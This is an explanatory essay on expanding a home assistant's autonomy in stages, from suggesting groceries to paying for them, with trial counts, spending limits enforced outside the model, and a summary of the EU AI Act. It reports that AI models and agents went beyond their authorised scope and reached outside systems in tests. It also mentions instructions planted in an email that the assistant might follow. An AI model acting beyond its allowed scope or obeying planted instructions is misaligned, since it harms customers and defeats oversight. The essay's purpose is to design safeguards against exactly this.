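In 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This supports part of the argument for giving assistants more to do one step at a time, because testers found a serious failure before the public had the model and the company called off the launch as a result.

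The same result casts doubt on whether a company can limit an assistant just by telling it what it may do. In 2026, AI agents from more than one company also went beyond the limits of their tests and reached outside systems. Limits for a home assistant therefore belong in the payment service, the door lock and the account settings, where they apply even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

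Anthropic moved in the other direction in February. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version of its safety policy dropped that pledge and that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. A company might reasonably argue that stopping alone would only let less careful rivals set the pace. But a check that depends on being ahead disappears when the race is close, when the company is most tempted to neglect safety.

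Even after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI could still release a later version of its shelved model. Both companies have shown that they can pause, but each decides for itself when and for how long.

These decisions concern the most powerful models, which can do far more than a smart speaker needs. They still matter for the home, because Alexa+ uses models from Anthropic as well as Amazon's own. Amazon should test a supplier's model before switching to it, even if the supplier already has, because the supplier has not tried it with every lock, shop and bank card that Alexa can reach.

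### What does the EU's AI Act require?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI mainly by how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, including software used to rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Some AI in products such as medical devices and lifts also counts as high-risk. Users of chatbots and voice assistants generally have to be told that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Most other uses carry few duties. Makers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, which depend on the model.

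The Act's first bans began to apply in February 2025, and the obligations for general-purpose models followed that August. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

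The Act fits the stepwise argument in some respects. A company that gives an existing system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. A substantial change to a high-risk system can require a new assessment, much as a new version restarts the count of clean trials. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it, and must help them guard against automation bias.

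But sorting by use does little to control how much an assistant does without asking. Using a language model to rank job applicants is high-risk even if the shop owner who uses it makes every decision herself. A home assistant that moves from suggesting groceries to paying for them normally stays in the same category, because household shopping isn't on the high-risk list. The customer has to rely on consumer and payment law, and on the limits the company chooses to set.

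### From suggesting groceries to paying for them

A company that wants its assistant to pay for groceries could begin with a limited task. The assistant may choose from 20 products the household has bought before, spend up to $30 once a week, and send the order only to the home address. The payment service, not the model, enforces these limits and rejects any other order. If someone plants instructions in an email and the assistant follows them, the worst result is an unwanted delivery of groceries the household has bought before.

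Suppose the company will accept an average loss of 3 cents an order. A wrong order costs at most $30, so the assistant can be wrong no more than once in 1,000 orders. The rule of three then requires 3,000 trials without an error.

| What the assistant does | What the company needs first |
|---|---|
| Suggests a shopping list | Tests on the 20 products and many ways of asking for them |
| Fills the cart for the customer to check and pay | Evidence that customers can easily correct its suggestions |
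| Pays after the customer taps "yes" on a phone | 3,000 clean trial orders and spending limits outside the model |
| Pays without asking, with 24 hours to cancel | 3,000 clean paid orders on the same version, checked by auditors |

For the trial orders, customers should shop as usual while the assistant records what it would have bought. This avoids counting approvals that people gave without looking. When the two lists differ, a reviewer asks the customer whether the assistant was wrong or they just wanted something else. The company also needs to check a random sample of the paid orders, because some dissatisfied customers may not complain.

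If one order in the first 3,000 is wrong, the company can leave the software unchanged and continue to about 4,700 orders. If it changes the software to fix the fault, it starts the count again. It should also collect enough orders from people whose speech the assistant often mishears. Until it has enough, those customers can keep confirming orders with a tap on the phone, which protects them without denying them the service.

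When the assistant starts paying without asking, the company can limit the first group to 3,000 orders. If the failure rate is within the rule's limit, at most three of these orders will be wrong on average, for a total loss of at most $90. After another clean stage, the company has a record of 6,000 orders and can allow 6,000 more. Ten such doublings raise the total from 3,000 to about three million. At two weeks a stage, this takes about five months, a modest delay for a company that expects to offer the service for years.

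The app should have a button that lets the customer go back to approving each order, and the company should test that button regularly. When the company introduces a new model, the customer approves each order again until the model has passed the trials. The spending limit rises only if the customer asks, and never above a ceiling she chose at the start. New sellers, medicines and anything non-refundable always require her approval.

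The company should also refund every wrong order, even one the customer approved, so that it loses money if it removes a useful check. If it later wants the assistant to buy flights, the assistant has to start again with suggestions, because its three million correct orders were all for groceries.
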